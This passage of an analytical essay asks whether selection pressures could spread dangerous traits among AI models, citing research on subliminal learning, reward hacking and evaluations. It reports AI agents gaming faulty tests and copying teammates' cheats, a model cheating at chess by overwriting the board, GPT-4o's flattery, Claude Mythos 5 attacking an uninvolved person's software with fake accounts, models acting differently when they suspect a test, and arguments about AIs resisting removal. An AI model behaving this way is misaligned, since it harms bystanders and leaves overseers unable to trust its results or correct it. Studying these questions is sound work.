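Another commenter suggests that firms may copy successful ideas from one another without reproducing. Alchian had treated imitation as the economic counterpart of heredity for the same reason, and explained some innovations as useful copying mistakes. If the unit is a business practice, many generations could pass within the life of one company. Imitation is a real form of inheritance among firms, but it is unreliable. The Indian mills had failed to copy methods that were decades old, and a further commenter points out that few American manufacturers adopted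 statistical quality control between the 1930s and the mid-1980s.

AI developers are corporations, so Yudkowsky's doubts apply to them as organisations. The doubts don't apply in the same way to their models, because a company can copy a trained model's files exactly. However, the next model it trains will not be an exact copy of the last.

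## Variation and inheritance among AI systems

Whether AI systems inherit traits faithfully depends on what counts as one system. There are at least five candidates.

| Individual | How a new one arises | What it shares with its source |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | A developer trains a network from scratch | Much of the data, design and method, but no weights (the learned numbers that determine what a model does) |
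| Fine-tuned version | Someone trains an existing model further | The starting weights |
| Running agent | Someone starts another session of a model | All the weights, though perhaps not the instructions |
| Prompt or memory file | A person or an agent copies some text | Every word, until someone edits it |
| Company | Employees leave to found a new one | Some people and habits |

Whether a trait is spreading can depend on whether we count base models or running agents. Suppose that one of ten base models cheats on tests, and 60% of running agents use that model. A year later, two of twelve base models cheat, but customers have switched to other models and only 30% of agents use either of the two. The share that cheats has risen from 10% to 17% among base models and fallen from 60% to 30% among agents.

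In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) built networks of 256 agents, and the share that cheated rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. Every agent ran the same model, and nobody changed its weights. The result therefore counts as the rapid spread of a trait only if the population consists of agents rather than models.

A selection argument should define its population by the unit that carries the trait. If a disposition to deceive lies in the weights, the population consists of models. If it lies in a file of shared notes, the population consists of texts, and deleting the file may remove the disposition.

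### Family trees of open models

The best records of descent are for fine-tuned versions of models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) analyzes data on 1.86 million models from Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models for others to download and modify. Many entries include the name of the model they came from, so the researchers could draw family trees. The tree of IBM's granite-3.1 contains 147 models and spans five generations. Eighteen of these models were made directly from the original, five by fine-tuning and the rest by compression, and only two of the eighteen had other models made from them.

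Laufer and colleagues compared models by their metadata, such as the licence, languages and task that the uploader lists. Models in the same family resembled one another far more than random pairs did. Still, a model and its fine-tuned child had different licences in 15% of cases and different tasks in 23%.

Child models apparently tended to depart from their parents in the same direction, rather than at random. If each child changed a random tenth of its parent's features, it would share 90% of them with the parent and only about 81% with a sibling, but siblings were more alike than parent and child. A single ordering of the licences, running mostly from restrictive or commercial terms to permissive ones, accounted for 84% of the licence changes. Some of these changes may have broken the terms of the original model. Lists of supported languages shrank towards English alone, and a child's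 documentation was about half as long as its parent's.

Laufer and colleagues think that market pressures and developers' habits explain the trends. That may be right, but only pressure on which models developers copy counts as selection. Pressure on what they change when they copy a model belongs to the transmission term, and Godfrey-Smith's stricter recipe requires inheritance without this kind of directional bias. Someone who knew only which models had the most descendants would have missed the shift in licences.

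The study cannot show whether related models tend to share dangerous traits, because its metadata describes models without testing their behaviour. For example, a fine-tuned model can have the same licence as its parent but be less honest.

### Whether systems differ in dangerous traits

Models from different companies can give surprisingly similar answers to harmless questions. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 open-ended requests to a large set of models, collected 50 answers to each request from every model, and scored how similar the answers were in meaning. The average similarity between pairs of different models ranged from 71% to 82%. Two models from the same company wrote an identical motto for a social media page about success and wealth.

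These figures overstate the convergence. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) note in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that two answers to the same request share a topic and a format even when their ideas differ. Among pairs of answers with different ideas, 20–32% still scored above 0.8, a threshold the original study used for convergence. The original study's pairs exceeded that threshold two to three times as often, so some real similarity remains. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the 750 answers compared it to a river, but nobody collected answers from people as a baseline.

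Models that all compare time to a river can still behave differently in other ways, and Vaid found that they differ in how often they cheat. The experiments used programming problems in which one test was wrong, so an agent could pass only by cheating, which meant tailoring its code to the tests. The instructions forbade this and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete a task. When agents could see that one teammate's cheat had been accepted, 96% of those running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna cheated, as did 86% of those running gpt-4.1 and 58% of those running gpt-5.6-terra. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 of its cases.

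That is a large difference in a trait that matters, so the variation premise holds for at least one kind of misbehaviour. But the ranking of the models depends on the setting. When the models could not see an accepted cheat, gpt-4.1 cheated least of the three OpenAI models (9%, against 17% for gpt-5.6-terra and 44% for gpt-5.6-luna). Vaid also cites another team's study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. A customer who wanted the more honest of two models might choose one after watching them work alone and the other after watching them work in a team. Selection can consistently favour a trait only if the models keep roughly the same order on it across the settings in which people choose between them.

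Successive models from one company differ too. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reports in *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* that GPT-5 showed deceptive tendencies less often than o3, an earlier OpenAI model. Anthropic describes its Mythos 5.1 as less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. On other measures, models hardly differ, which leaves selection little to act on. Monitoring flagged certain kinds of misconduct in fewer than 0.01% of Claude Opus 5's completions, a rate Anthropic calls comparable to Mythos 5's.

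### Exact copies and designed changes

When systems differ only slightly in a trait, selection among them can change its average only slightly, even if the differences perfectly predict which systems get copied. Suppose half of all systems misbehave in 0.01% of tasks and the other half in 0.005%, and that people copy the worse half 50% more. The average rate rises from 0.0075% to 0.008%. However long this continues, the average can't exceed 0.01% unless a worse variant appears.

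In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, Yudkowsky notes that Price's equation depends on covariance, which shrinks as variation shrinks, and not on correlation, which need not shrink. The essay's example is a tiny machine that builds copies of itself from encrypted instructions. If changing one bit scrambles all the instructions, no machine can pass on a slightly different design. Some other fault might still be passed on and even speed up copying, but cutting the time per copy from 1,000 seconds to 999.99999 would be far too small an advantage to matter.

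Computers can copy model files without error and check the result, so new variants must come from somewhere other than copying. Kruijssen (2026), in *Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution*, makes the stronger claim that heritable variation "is not naturally present in modern AI systems". Random changes to the weights of a well-trained model generally make it worse at the task it learned, but they can help a group of models when the task keeps changing. Kruijssen had to add such changes deliberately in simulations with simple statistical models, where the best performer after the task changed came from the randomly altered group about 80% of the time.

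The quoted sentence is too strong if taken literally, because the Hugging Face trees contain many inherited differences. Developers created those differences by training models further for some purpose. Unlike random mutations, developers' changes can be aimed at a particular result. For example, a developer who notices deception in a model can change the next one to reduce it. Boudry and Friederich ask whether new variants among AI systems will come mainly from copying errors or from deliberate design, and whether the changes will be small or large. They find no clear answer in Hendrycks.

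Whether developers direct the variation in a trait probably depends on whether they can see it. Training that improves a model's coding may also make it more willing to cheat, and if nobody tests for cheating, nobody will correct it. Such side effects arise regardless of how dangerous they are, even though a person designed the training. For traits developers can see, designed variation may shape the next models more than selection does.

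### How a trait reaches the next model

Copying a model's weights passes on everything they contain. Fine-tuning starts from those weights and passes on whatever the further training doesn't change. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model to imitate a "teacher", using either the teacher's text or the probabilities it assigns to each possible next word. Developers may also train a new model partly on an older model's text, which has a similar effect.

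A model trained from scratch inherits no weights from its predecessor, but companies reuse much of their earlier work. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes how the developers of GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, applied its predecessor's fine-tuning recipe to a larger and more varied set of tasks. The research organisation Forethought argues in *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* that the behaviour that developers aim for in current models will strongly influence later, more powerful ones.

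When a company copies a recipe from one model to the next, the two can be alike even if neither has learned anything from the other. If the recipe tends to produce deceptive models, withdrawing one of them will not help, because the next will be much the same. Dropping the recipe as well may remove deceptiveness from the company's products altogether.

### Subliminal learning

A student can also acquire traits that its training data doesn't appear to contain. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set out the procedure:

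1. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers in the right format.
3. They fine-tune a student on the remaining numbers, without the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student sometimes names cats much more often than before. Preferences for animals are harmless, but misaligned behaviour can be transmitted in the same way, and *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports the effect on seven further tasks. In the original experiments, the effect depended on the teacher and student sharing a base model. In *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026), a preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a model from the Qwen family.

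Cloud and colleagues also gave a mathematical reason for this dependence. In a simplified version, let the base model have weights $\theta_0$ and the teacher $\theta_0 + \Delta$, where $\Delta$ is a small change that includes the love of cats. For any given input, let $J$ record how the model's output responds to a slight change in each weight. The teacher's output then differs from the base model's by about $J\Delta$. If a student starts at $\theta_0$ and takes one training step of size $\eta$ to reduce half the squared difference between its output and the teacher's, its weights change by $\eta J^{\top}J\Delta$. The overlap between the student's change and the teacher's is

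$$\Delta^{\top}\left(\eta J^{\top}J\Delta\right) = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2 \geq 0.$$

The overlap is never negative, whatever the input. Imitating the teacher on lists of numbers therefore tends to pull the student's weights in the teacher's direction, and some of the love of cats may come along. A student with different starting weights has a different $J$, and nothing guarantees any overlap. (The argument doesn't guarantee that a particular trait will transfer, only that the weights will not move the opposite way overall.)

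Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested how much the teacher and student must share. They used small language models, mostly with 160 million weights, and counted the students that preferred the target animal more strongly than every comparison student did.

| What teacher and student share | Students above every comparison student | Median rise among those students |
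|---|---|---|
| The whole base model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Initial weights, but not the order of the training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of the training data, but not initial weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Not even the architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

Subliminal transfer does not strictly require a shared base model, but it is usually much weaker without one. It would therefore mostly pass traits from one version of a company's model to the next, and seldom between companies. Visible habits can pass to any student model that imitates them, so distillation between companies could still spread those habits. It is unclear how much of this distillation takes place. According to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, distillation is not the major factor in how Chinese developers keep up with American ones.

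Nief and colleagues doubt that subliminal learning is a dependable channel. They attribute it to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small addition to the weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. When they trained all the weights, the effect disappeared. Tang and colleagues did get transfer when training all the weights, though in a much smaller model. The prompt made an even greater difference. One student model mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers when tested with the system prompt from its training, and in 0.9% when tested with a different one. A trait can therefore pass to a successor and go undetected until someone tests for it in the right setting.

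More complicated behaviour can also partly transfer. Dubiński and colleagues altered a teacher so that it cheated at chess against a program it could not beat honestly, for instance by overwriting the position on the board. The teacher tried to cheat in every game. Students trained only on its lists of numbers tried in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the unaltered base model. Number lists from unaltered teachers did not have this effect. On average, students acquired a little over half of the teacher's extra tendency to cheat.

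*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) compares fine-tuning on text from a misaligned teacher model with two forms of distillation, and concludes that the teacher determines the direction of the transfer while the data determines its size. If so, a company that filters its training text for bad content could still pass on some of a bad teacher's behaviour.

### Cheating that passes between agents

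AI agents can pick up behaviour from one another while running, without any training. Biologists would call this horizontal transmission. Vaid had teams of agents work on problems with faulty tests and gave each agent access to a record of its teammates' code. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. After an accepted cheat appeared in the record, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

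Rejecting the cheat did not stop it from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then read the record also cheated. Agents may have taken an accepted cheat as a sign of permission, as many said in their written reasoning. They may also have learned a method that worked, which would explain why they copied rejected cheats. In the large networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Warnings from honest agents kept the overall share of agents that cheated at 12% instead of 30%.

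The habit of cheating faded quickly once the record was gone. Among agents that started a new problem in the same conversation with an empty record, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, so one handover cut the gap from 38 points to 7. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on their second problem.

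Cheating passed very easily between agents working together but hardly at all to later ones. This would change if a company kept the record for later agents to read, or used it to train its next model. Vaid leaves open whether lasting misalignment would follow. Most of the experiments used a single model, and all used programming problems with one faulty test, so other kinds of misconduct may spread less easily.

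### Models that reason about their own training

An animal cannot choose which of its genes its offspring inherit, but a model that understands how training works might be able to preserve a particular trait through how it behaves during training. The essay *training agents on the aftermath of their actions* cites evidence that models sometimes consider how their present behaviour will affect later versions, and that in some cases they describe those versions as their future selves.

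If reasoning like this worked, it would make the trait that prompts it more heritable. A rare trait that retraining removes from half of its carriers' copies can spread only if people copy the carriers more than twice as much as other systems. If the carriers' behaviour in training reduced the loss to a tenth of the copies, people would need to copy them only just over 11% more than other systems. At present this is little more than a possibility, since a model can reason about preserving a trait without affecting whether training preserves it.

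### How faithful inheritance has to be

Hendrycks asks for "some similarity" between generations. That is enough to meet Lewontin's condition, but the degree of similarity determines how much selection can achieve.

Suppose a model is unusually deceptive, but later models tend to fall back towards a fixed baseline, perhaps because every developer gives each new model the same safety training. If the correlation between a model and its successor is $r$, and the amount of variation stays the same, the successor keeps on average a fraction $r$ of the model's difference from the baseline. After $n$ generations, a fraction $r^n$ remains. If selection also increases deceptiveness by the same amount in every generation, the gains and losses eventually balance, and the total increase can never exceed $1/(1-r)$ times the gain from the first round.

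| Correlation with successor | Advantage left after 4 generations | Generations until half is left | Limit on the total gain, relative to the first round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6% | 1 | 2 times |
| 0.9 | 66% | 7 | 10 times |
| 0.99 | 96% | 69 | 100 times |

With a correlation of 0.5, a thousand rounds of selection could achieve only twice as much as one. If each student in the chess experiment became the teacher for the next, and each transfer kept the same share of the cheating above the base model's rate of 11% as the first did, cheating would fall from 100% of games to 58%, 36%, 24% and then 18%. Nobody has run such a chain, and later transfers might keep more or less than the first.

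Gains from selection can last even when the correlation between parent and offspring is low. Wool weight in sheep may have a heritability of only 0.3, but a farmer's progress does not vanish when selection stops, because the weak resemblance comes largely from differences in the animals' surroundings, while the genes pass on almost unchanged. Researchers can check whether AI models lose a trait or pass it on intact by comparing models two generations apart. If each generation loses half of what it received, a correlation of 0.5 between parent and child falls to 0.25 between grandparent and grandchild. If the trait passes on intact and the tests are merely noisy, the correlation stays near 0.5. Laufer and colleagues found that models were less alike two generations apart than one, which looks like real loss, but they found this only in metadata.

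Hendrycks also argues that rapid development does not undermine the retention of traits, since it only fits more generations into a year. But if each generation loses part of a trait, faster development also speeds up the loss. His argument is stronger for a disposition that already exists and gives a system a large advantage, because such a trait can spread without building on many earlier gains.

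Boudry and Friederich also argue that natural selection "loses traction" as lines of descent become tangled. Developers borrow ideas from rivals and from open models, so a new system may owe its features to many predecessors. Large redesigns weaken selection further, because the new model may keep little of what made the old one successful.

Copying between companies weakens selection among models. If a deceptive model wins customers and its rivals copy the training method behind it, the original model loses its advantage, but both the method and the deception have spread. Borrowing therefore does not shield a population from selection. Antibiotic resistance, for example, spread faster because bacteria swap genes. When companies borrow from each other, it is harder to predict which company's models will have a trait, but the borrowing can make it easier for the trait to reach all of them.

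## Whether dangerous traits help AI systems spread

A trait can vary among AI systems and pass faithfully to their successors without becoming common. For selection to spread it, people must copy, keep or imitate the systems that have it more than those that don't. In the Price equation, this is a positive covariance between the trait and the number of copies. For dangerous traits, it is hard to judge whether this condition holds, because the trait would harm the people who choose which systems to copy in some cases but not in others.

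### Hendrycks's reasons

Hendrycks offers several reasons to expect the covariance to be positive. One is that an agent whose only instruction about the law is not to get caught breaking it has more options than a law-abiding agent. It should do at least as well if it uses the extra options only when they are worth the risk. Suppose breaking a rule saves a company $10,000 but carries a 1% chance of discovery, which would cost it $2 million. The expected loss from discovery is $20,000, more than the saving, so the company is better off with an agent that never considers breaking the rule, unless the alternative is an agent that is good at judging such odds. As agents get better at judging them, fines give companies less reason to prefer law-abiding agents. They give no such reason where they are smaller than the profits from breaking the law, a case Hendrycks mentions.

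A second reason is that customers choose systems that seem useful, whether or not they are. Developers train models partly on people's ratings, and people give higher ratings to answers they believe are right. When a model has information its raters lack, this training can favour answers that confirm the raters' mistakes or leave out something important but unwelcome, a tendency usually called sycophancy.

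Hendrycks also argues that systems that are hard to remove will persist. An AI could become hard to remove by persuading its operators that an off-switch makes it less reliable, or by making them depend on it. He writes that an AI that does not preserve itself is less likely to propagate "by definition", but this confuses lasting with being copied. A company could switch a model off every night and still install it on a million machines. Resistance to removal helps a system spread only if it keeps more users than it puts off. Customers may prefer software they can drop easily, and Internet Explorer died out although Microsoft had made it difficult to remove.

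The last of these traits is power-seeking. An agent with more money, access or influence can do more for its owner, who then has a reason to keep it and recommend it.

Hendrycks thinks competition is already eroding safety. Programmers once wrote explicit rules, then chose which features of the data a system should use, and now let systems learn the features. Researchers who used to talk about designing AI now talk about "steering" it. Within days of ChatGPT's release, users got it to explain how to make bombs and drugs. Hendrycks accepts that companies have some economic incentive to make their models safe, but thinks the desire for performance outweighs it.

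The ChatGPT example has the same weakness as the forecast about heavy voles. ChatGPT spread widely and had a dangerous flaw, but people adopted it because it was useful, and an equally useful version without the flaw would probably have spread just as far. The history of the field supports a more modest argument, that a dangerous trait can spread without any advantage of its own if developers cannot separate it from something customers want. Sulphonamide resistance persisted in a similar way, because its genes travelled with resistance to drugs that doctors still prescribed. On this argument, the dangerous trait will spread until somebody finds a way to separate it from what customers want.

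### Customers who want obedience

The computer scientist Pedro Domingos expected the market to select for the opposite traits. In a 2015 book quoted by Boudry and Friederich, he writes that a system that didn't do what we want would soon die out, and that the ones that multiply will be those with "even a slight edge in serving us better". Boudry and Friederich agree that selfish or deceitful systems will be at a disadvantage, because developers will try to weed out those that show signs of these traits. Dog breeders have similarly killed aggressive dogs or prevented them from breeding.

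Boudry and Friederich also argue that competition need not make a technology more dangerous. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers care about safety, regulators enforce standards and accidents are expensive. The Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed security failures at Pan Am, and the lawsuits that followed contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear plants now cause very few deaths for the energy they produce, although early critics of nuclear power expected competing operators to skimp on safety.

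Boudry and Friederich concede that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft and reactors. A reactor can fail in a limited number of well-understood ways, whereas a general-purpose AI could do harm in many ways that nobody has listed. Engineers also understand reactors far better than they understand trained networks. They reply that breeders managed for millennia without understanding genes. Breeders' experiments sometimes went wrong, as when new potato varieties turned out to be poisonous, but their ignorance did not make the selection blind. Boudry and Friederich add that a system with many uses will have to satisfy many different testers and customers, none of whom has a reason to reward selfishness.

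The last claim is too strong, since some customers have a reason to reward behaviour that harms other people. Airline safety is a favourable case for Boudry and Friederich because crashes are impossible to hide and kill the airline's own customers. Diesel cars are a less favourable one. Volkswagen fitted about 11 million of them with software that recognised an emissions test and cut pollution only during the test. The cars performed well and other people breathed the fumes, so buyers had little reason to look for the fault. The cars sold for years until American regulators exposed the software in 2015.

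Whether a dangerous trait makes an AI system less competitive depends largely on whom the trait harms and whether they can tell. Users have a reason to replace an agent once they find out it cheats them, but they may value it more if it cheats a rival or a regulator on their behalf. Flattery is a different case because it may harm users who enjoy it and would knowingly choose it.

### Cowen's objection

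The economist Tyler Cowen complained that Hendrycks had reached an extreme conclusion without a formal model, although biology and economics have many suitable ones. In his Marginal Revolution post *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, Cowen asks for a model with two features.

The first is that people will copy and recommend the AIs that please them, at least early on. They were already choosing GPT-4 over GPT-3.5 for that reason. Some people might want a ruthless assistant, but Cowen says he does not look for ruthlessness when he hires. He thinks the main question is how much of it people want.

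The second feature is that people can make contracts, or something like contracts, with AIs. Economists study how a principal (an employer, say) can get good work from an agent whose effort the principal can't see. If the agent doesn't mind risk, the principal can make all of the agent's reward depend on the result, and the agent will work as hard as the principal wants. An agent that dislikes risk needs some guaranteed reward, so it will shirk a little. Cowen argues that if AIs shirked altogether, people would stop investing in them, so selection would work against shirking.

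Cowen also complains that Hendrycks supports his account of incentives with odd anecdotes. In one, a dog in Paris pushes children into the Seine because people had given it a steak for rescuing a child. In another, people in colonial Delhi breed cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones, a story that Cowen thinks is probably false. The anecdotes may be poor evidence, but they illustrate a limit of Cowen's own proposal. A contract can reward only the results that the principal measures, so if an agent can fake those results, the contract rewards faking. Cowen's point about pleasing people has the same limit, because people can be pleased or displeased only by what they notice.

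### A simple model of detection

A very small model can combine the appeal of a trait with the chance that someone notices it and objects. It is an illustration, not an estimate for any real product. Suppose a trait raises adoption by a fraction $b$, so that each carrier would leave $1+b$ copies for every copy that another system leaves. Before each round of copying, somebody detects and eliminates a carrier with probability $d$. Relative to one copy for each of the other systems, a carrier then leaves on average

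$$(1+b)(1-d)$$

copies. The trait spreads only if this is greater than 1, which means

$$d < \frac{b}{1+b}.$$

| Rise in adoption from the trait ($b$) | Share of carriers that someone must eliminate each round to stop it |
|---|---|
| 5% | 4.8% |
| 20% | 16.7% |
| 50% | 33.3% |
| 100% | 50% |
| 300% | 75% |

If a trait gives only a modest advantage, a controller can miss most of its carriers and still make it decline. For example, if the trait raises adoption by 20%, eliminating one carrier in five is enough. If customers dislike the trait, $b$ is negative and the trait declines even without detection, which is the case Domingos has in mind.

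The probability $d$ covers both finding the trait and acting on it. If a company's tests find 60% of carriers, but it withdraws only a quarter of those because the rest sell well, it eliminates 15% of carriers, slightly less than the 16.7% needed to stop a trait with a 20% advantage. False alarms raise the threshold. If inspectors also eliminate a fraction $f$ of harmless systems, it becomes $(b+f)/(1+b)$. With $b$ at 20% and $f$ at 10%, they must eliminate 25% of carriers.

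Software is easier to control in one respect, because its copies are identical. A developer who finds a fault in one running copy of a model knows that the other copies have the same weights and can withdraw them all, whereas a farmer who finds one diseased sheep has to examine the rest of the flock. If a fault appears in one conversation in 10,000, a million conversations will contain about a hundred examples, and one alert user may be enough to expose it. But someone has to recognise the fault and be willing to act on it.

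Nothing in the model determines $b$, its most important number. Hendrycks thinks $b$ is positive for traits such as deception, while Boudry and Friederich think it is mostly negative, at least for traits developers can see. The model also treats $d$ as fixed, although a trait that helps a system avoid detection will lower $d$. Two episodes give some evidence on these points.

### Flattery in GPT-4o

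On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users excessively. The updated model praised obviously bad ideas and encouraged users' anger and doubts. After three days of complaints and mockery, OpenAI began to withdraw the update.

OpenAI explained in May that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had been keeping flattery in check. It then gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers had reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of OpenAI's release tests measured flattery, and the company decided to release the model based on the users' response.

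User approval favoured flattery at two stages. The ratings changed what the training produced, which is a change in transmission, and the trial helped one version get chosen over another, which is selection. Both effects support Hendrycks's claim that AI systems can win adoption by seeming useful. Cowen's first assumption is also less reassuring than it sounds, because a model can please people without serving them well.

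The withdrawal supports the other side. In the model, $d$ was close to 1, because the flattery was so crude that thousands of people noticed it at once, and keeping it hurt the company's reputation. Milder flattery might have won similar ratings without an outcry. The episode is therefore weak evidence of how well a developer would control a version that was only somewhat too agreeable.

Users later campaigned to keep GPT-4o itself. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed the older model from ChatGPT. Many users protested, and some described losing a friend. Within days the company restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. It also made GPT-5 warmer, and reported that this had not increased sycophancy. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026, despite another campaign to save it, and said that only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day.

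Hendrycks had predicted an AI so charming that its users would protest at losing it, and this case comes close. Users' attachment kept the model in service for about six months longer than OpenAI intended, and OpenAI copied some of its manner into the successor. However, the model that people campaigned for was not the version that OpenAI had withdrawn in April, and they may have valued its warmth or writing style more than any flattery. OpenAI eventually retired the model despite its small, devoted group of users.

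### Attacks in simulated security tests

A more serious case comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. During a security exercise in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into software maintained by a real person unconnected to the exercise, and used fake accounts to pressure that person. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, all with its cyber safeguards disabled. AISI (2026) reports that the attempt caused no real-world harm.

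*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) then tested whether other models would do the same. The researchers gave eight models a set of 100 simulated security challenges. In each, the model had an approved target and a record of failed attempts to reach it, and could attack an outsider instead. The researchers counted how often a model went as far as trying to attack the outsider, and noted which reasons appeared in its written reasoning when it did not.

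| Model | Runs with an attempted attack | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | practical obstacles |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | practical obstacles |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | harmful or outside the task |
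| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | harmful or outside the task |

Among Anthropic's models, the rate fell from 60% to almost nothing after Mythos 5. But the newer models also noted much more often that they might be in a test of their alignment, meaning whether they act as their developers intend. Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues found that models that suspected such a test generally did not attack, so they can't tell whether the newer models are better behaved or just better at recognising tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about which explanation is right.

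The difference matters because, as in the earlier example of inspectors and hidden carriers, a harmful trait can spread while test results suggest it is disappearing. This can happen if the trait raises adoption and tests catch mainly the AI systems that have it but don't recognise a test, leaving the others to spread.

Nobody has shown that this happened at Anthropic. More capable models may recognise tests more easily whether or not anyone selects for it. But recognition does seem to affect behaviour. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites Anthropic's own finding that Mythos 5.2 internally treated an audit as a test and let that shape a real choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic gave little indication of whether this made the model's conduct look better or worse, or by how much.

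OpenAI's models showed the opposite trend. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra misbehaved more often than the company's two earlier models. Here too the tests are hard to interpret, because in 89% of runs Astra's reasoning stated that the results of its actions were fabricated. A model may behave worse when it thinks its surroundings aren't real, and better when it thinks someone is judging its character. GPT-5.5 recorded no misbehavior, but this is not very reassuring, since it mostly held back because an attack looked too difficult.

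Järviniemi and colleagues also found that questioning a model can be a poor way to detect the trait. They replayed the original incident in simulation from just before the attack, adding to the model's notes up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the target was a real person with no part in the exercise. When asked directly, Mythos 5 increasingly agreed that an attack would harm a real person and lay outside its task, but it attacked in every run when it resumed the task. Even with an explicit instruction not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 runs.

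These experiments show that a dangerous trait varies between models and can be hard to detect, but they do not measure whether it helps a model spread. No one compared sales of models that attack with sales of those that don't. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect, on what they call relatively indirect evidence, that the misconduct comes from training that rewards finishing the task. If they are right, customers who pay for persistence may also be getting the misconduct, which would then spread without any advantage of its own. If the fall in misconduct after Mythos 5 is genuine, developers can remove most of the misconduct and keep the persistence. The opposite trends at Anthropic and OpenAI are also evidence against strong shared market pressure, because the two companies sell to many of the same customers.

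### From spreading to selfishness

A trait that helps AI systems spread is selfish only if it does so at others' expense. Hendrycks supports the claim that such traits would be selfish by reviewing the mechanisms that make animals help one another and arguing that none of them would make AIs help people.

*Kin selection* favours helping relatives because they tend to carry the same inherited tendency to help. The biologist William Hamilton put the condition as

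$$rB > C,$$

where $C$ is what the helper loses in reproduction, $B$ is what the recipient gains, and $r$ is their relatedness. For full siblings $r$ is one half, so helping pays if the sibling gains more than twice what the helper loses. Two copies of the same AI model have an $r$ of 1, while an AI and a person share no line of inheritance at all. Hendrycks states the inequality the wrong way round, but his conclusion follows from the correct version. Kin selection could make AIs favour their own copies, and it gives them no reason to favour us.

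Through *reciprocity*, selection can favour helping someone who is likely to help in return. In the simplest case, it does so if the chance of meeting again is greater than $C/B$, where $C$ is what the helper gives up and $B$ is what it gets back. If the helper gives up 1 and gets back 5, any chance above 20% is enough. If it gets back less than 1, no chance is high enough. Hendrycks argues that people will have less and less to offer as AIs overtake them, and compares our position to that of ravens, with which people seldom cooperate. Reputation similarly favours helping only while the other side's good opinion is worth something.

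*Group selection* favours helpfulness if groups of helpers do better than other groups. Hendrycks expects all-AI groups to outcompete groups that mix AIs and people, unless the people add something. He also warns that selection among groups breeds hostility between them, as it has in chimpanzees, which cooperate within their own troop and attack others.

These arguments are fairly convincing about a world in which AIs no longer need people. They are less relevant to the present, when people supply the electricity, chips and money and decide which models to copy. Groups that include both people and AIs also have a legal advantage, since people can own companies and AIs can't. Hendrycks accepts that reciprocity would make sense as long as people can benefit AIs.

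The reasoning also has a gap, because showing that altruism towards people would not evolve doesn't show that harming people would. In biology, altruism means helping others in a way that reduces one's own reproduction. People don't need AI to be altruistic in this sense, as long as the behaviour that helps AI systems spread doesn't harm people. An obedient dog isn't our kin, and it isn't altruistic in the biological sense either, because breeders choose it and it leaves more puppies than a disobedient one. Similarly, an AI benefits from treating customers well if they copy it for that reason. Hendrycks half concedes the point when he describes incentives as more promising than the mechanisms he rejects.

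He also considers whether more intelligent AIs would be more moral. This would require reason to discover moral truths, those truths to be good for people, and AIs to act on them. He thinks it would be foolish to rely on all three being true, and gives the example of a utilitarian AI that concludes that replacing people with happier machines would increase total pleasure. This objection seems right, but it has little to do with selection.

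### Selecting people and AI as one unit

The evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey has proposed how selection itself could align the interests of people and AI. Separate organisms have merged into one several times. The cells of animals and plants, for example, descend from a merger of two kinds of microbe that once lived independently. After such a merger, neither partner can reproduce without the other, so selection acts on the pair.

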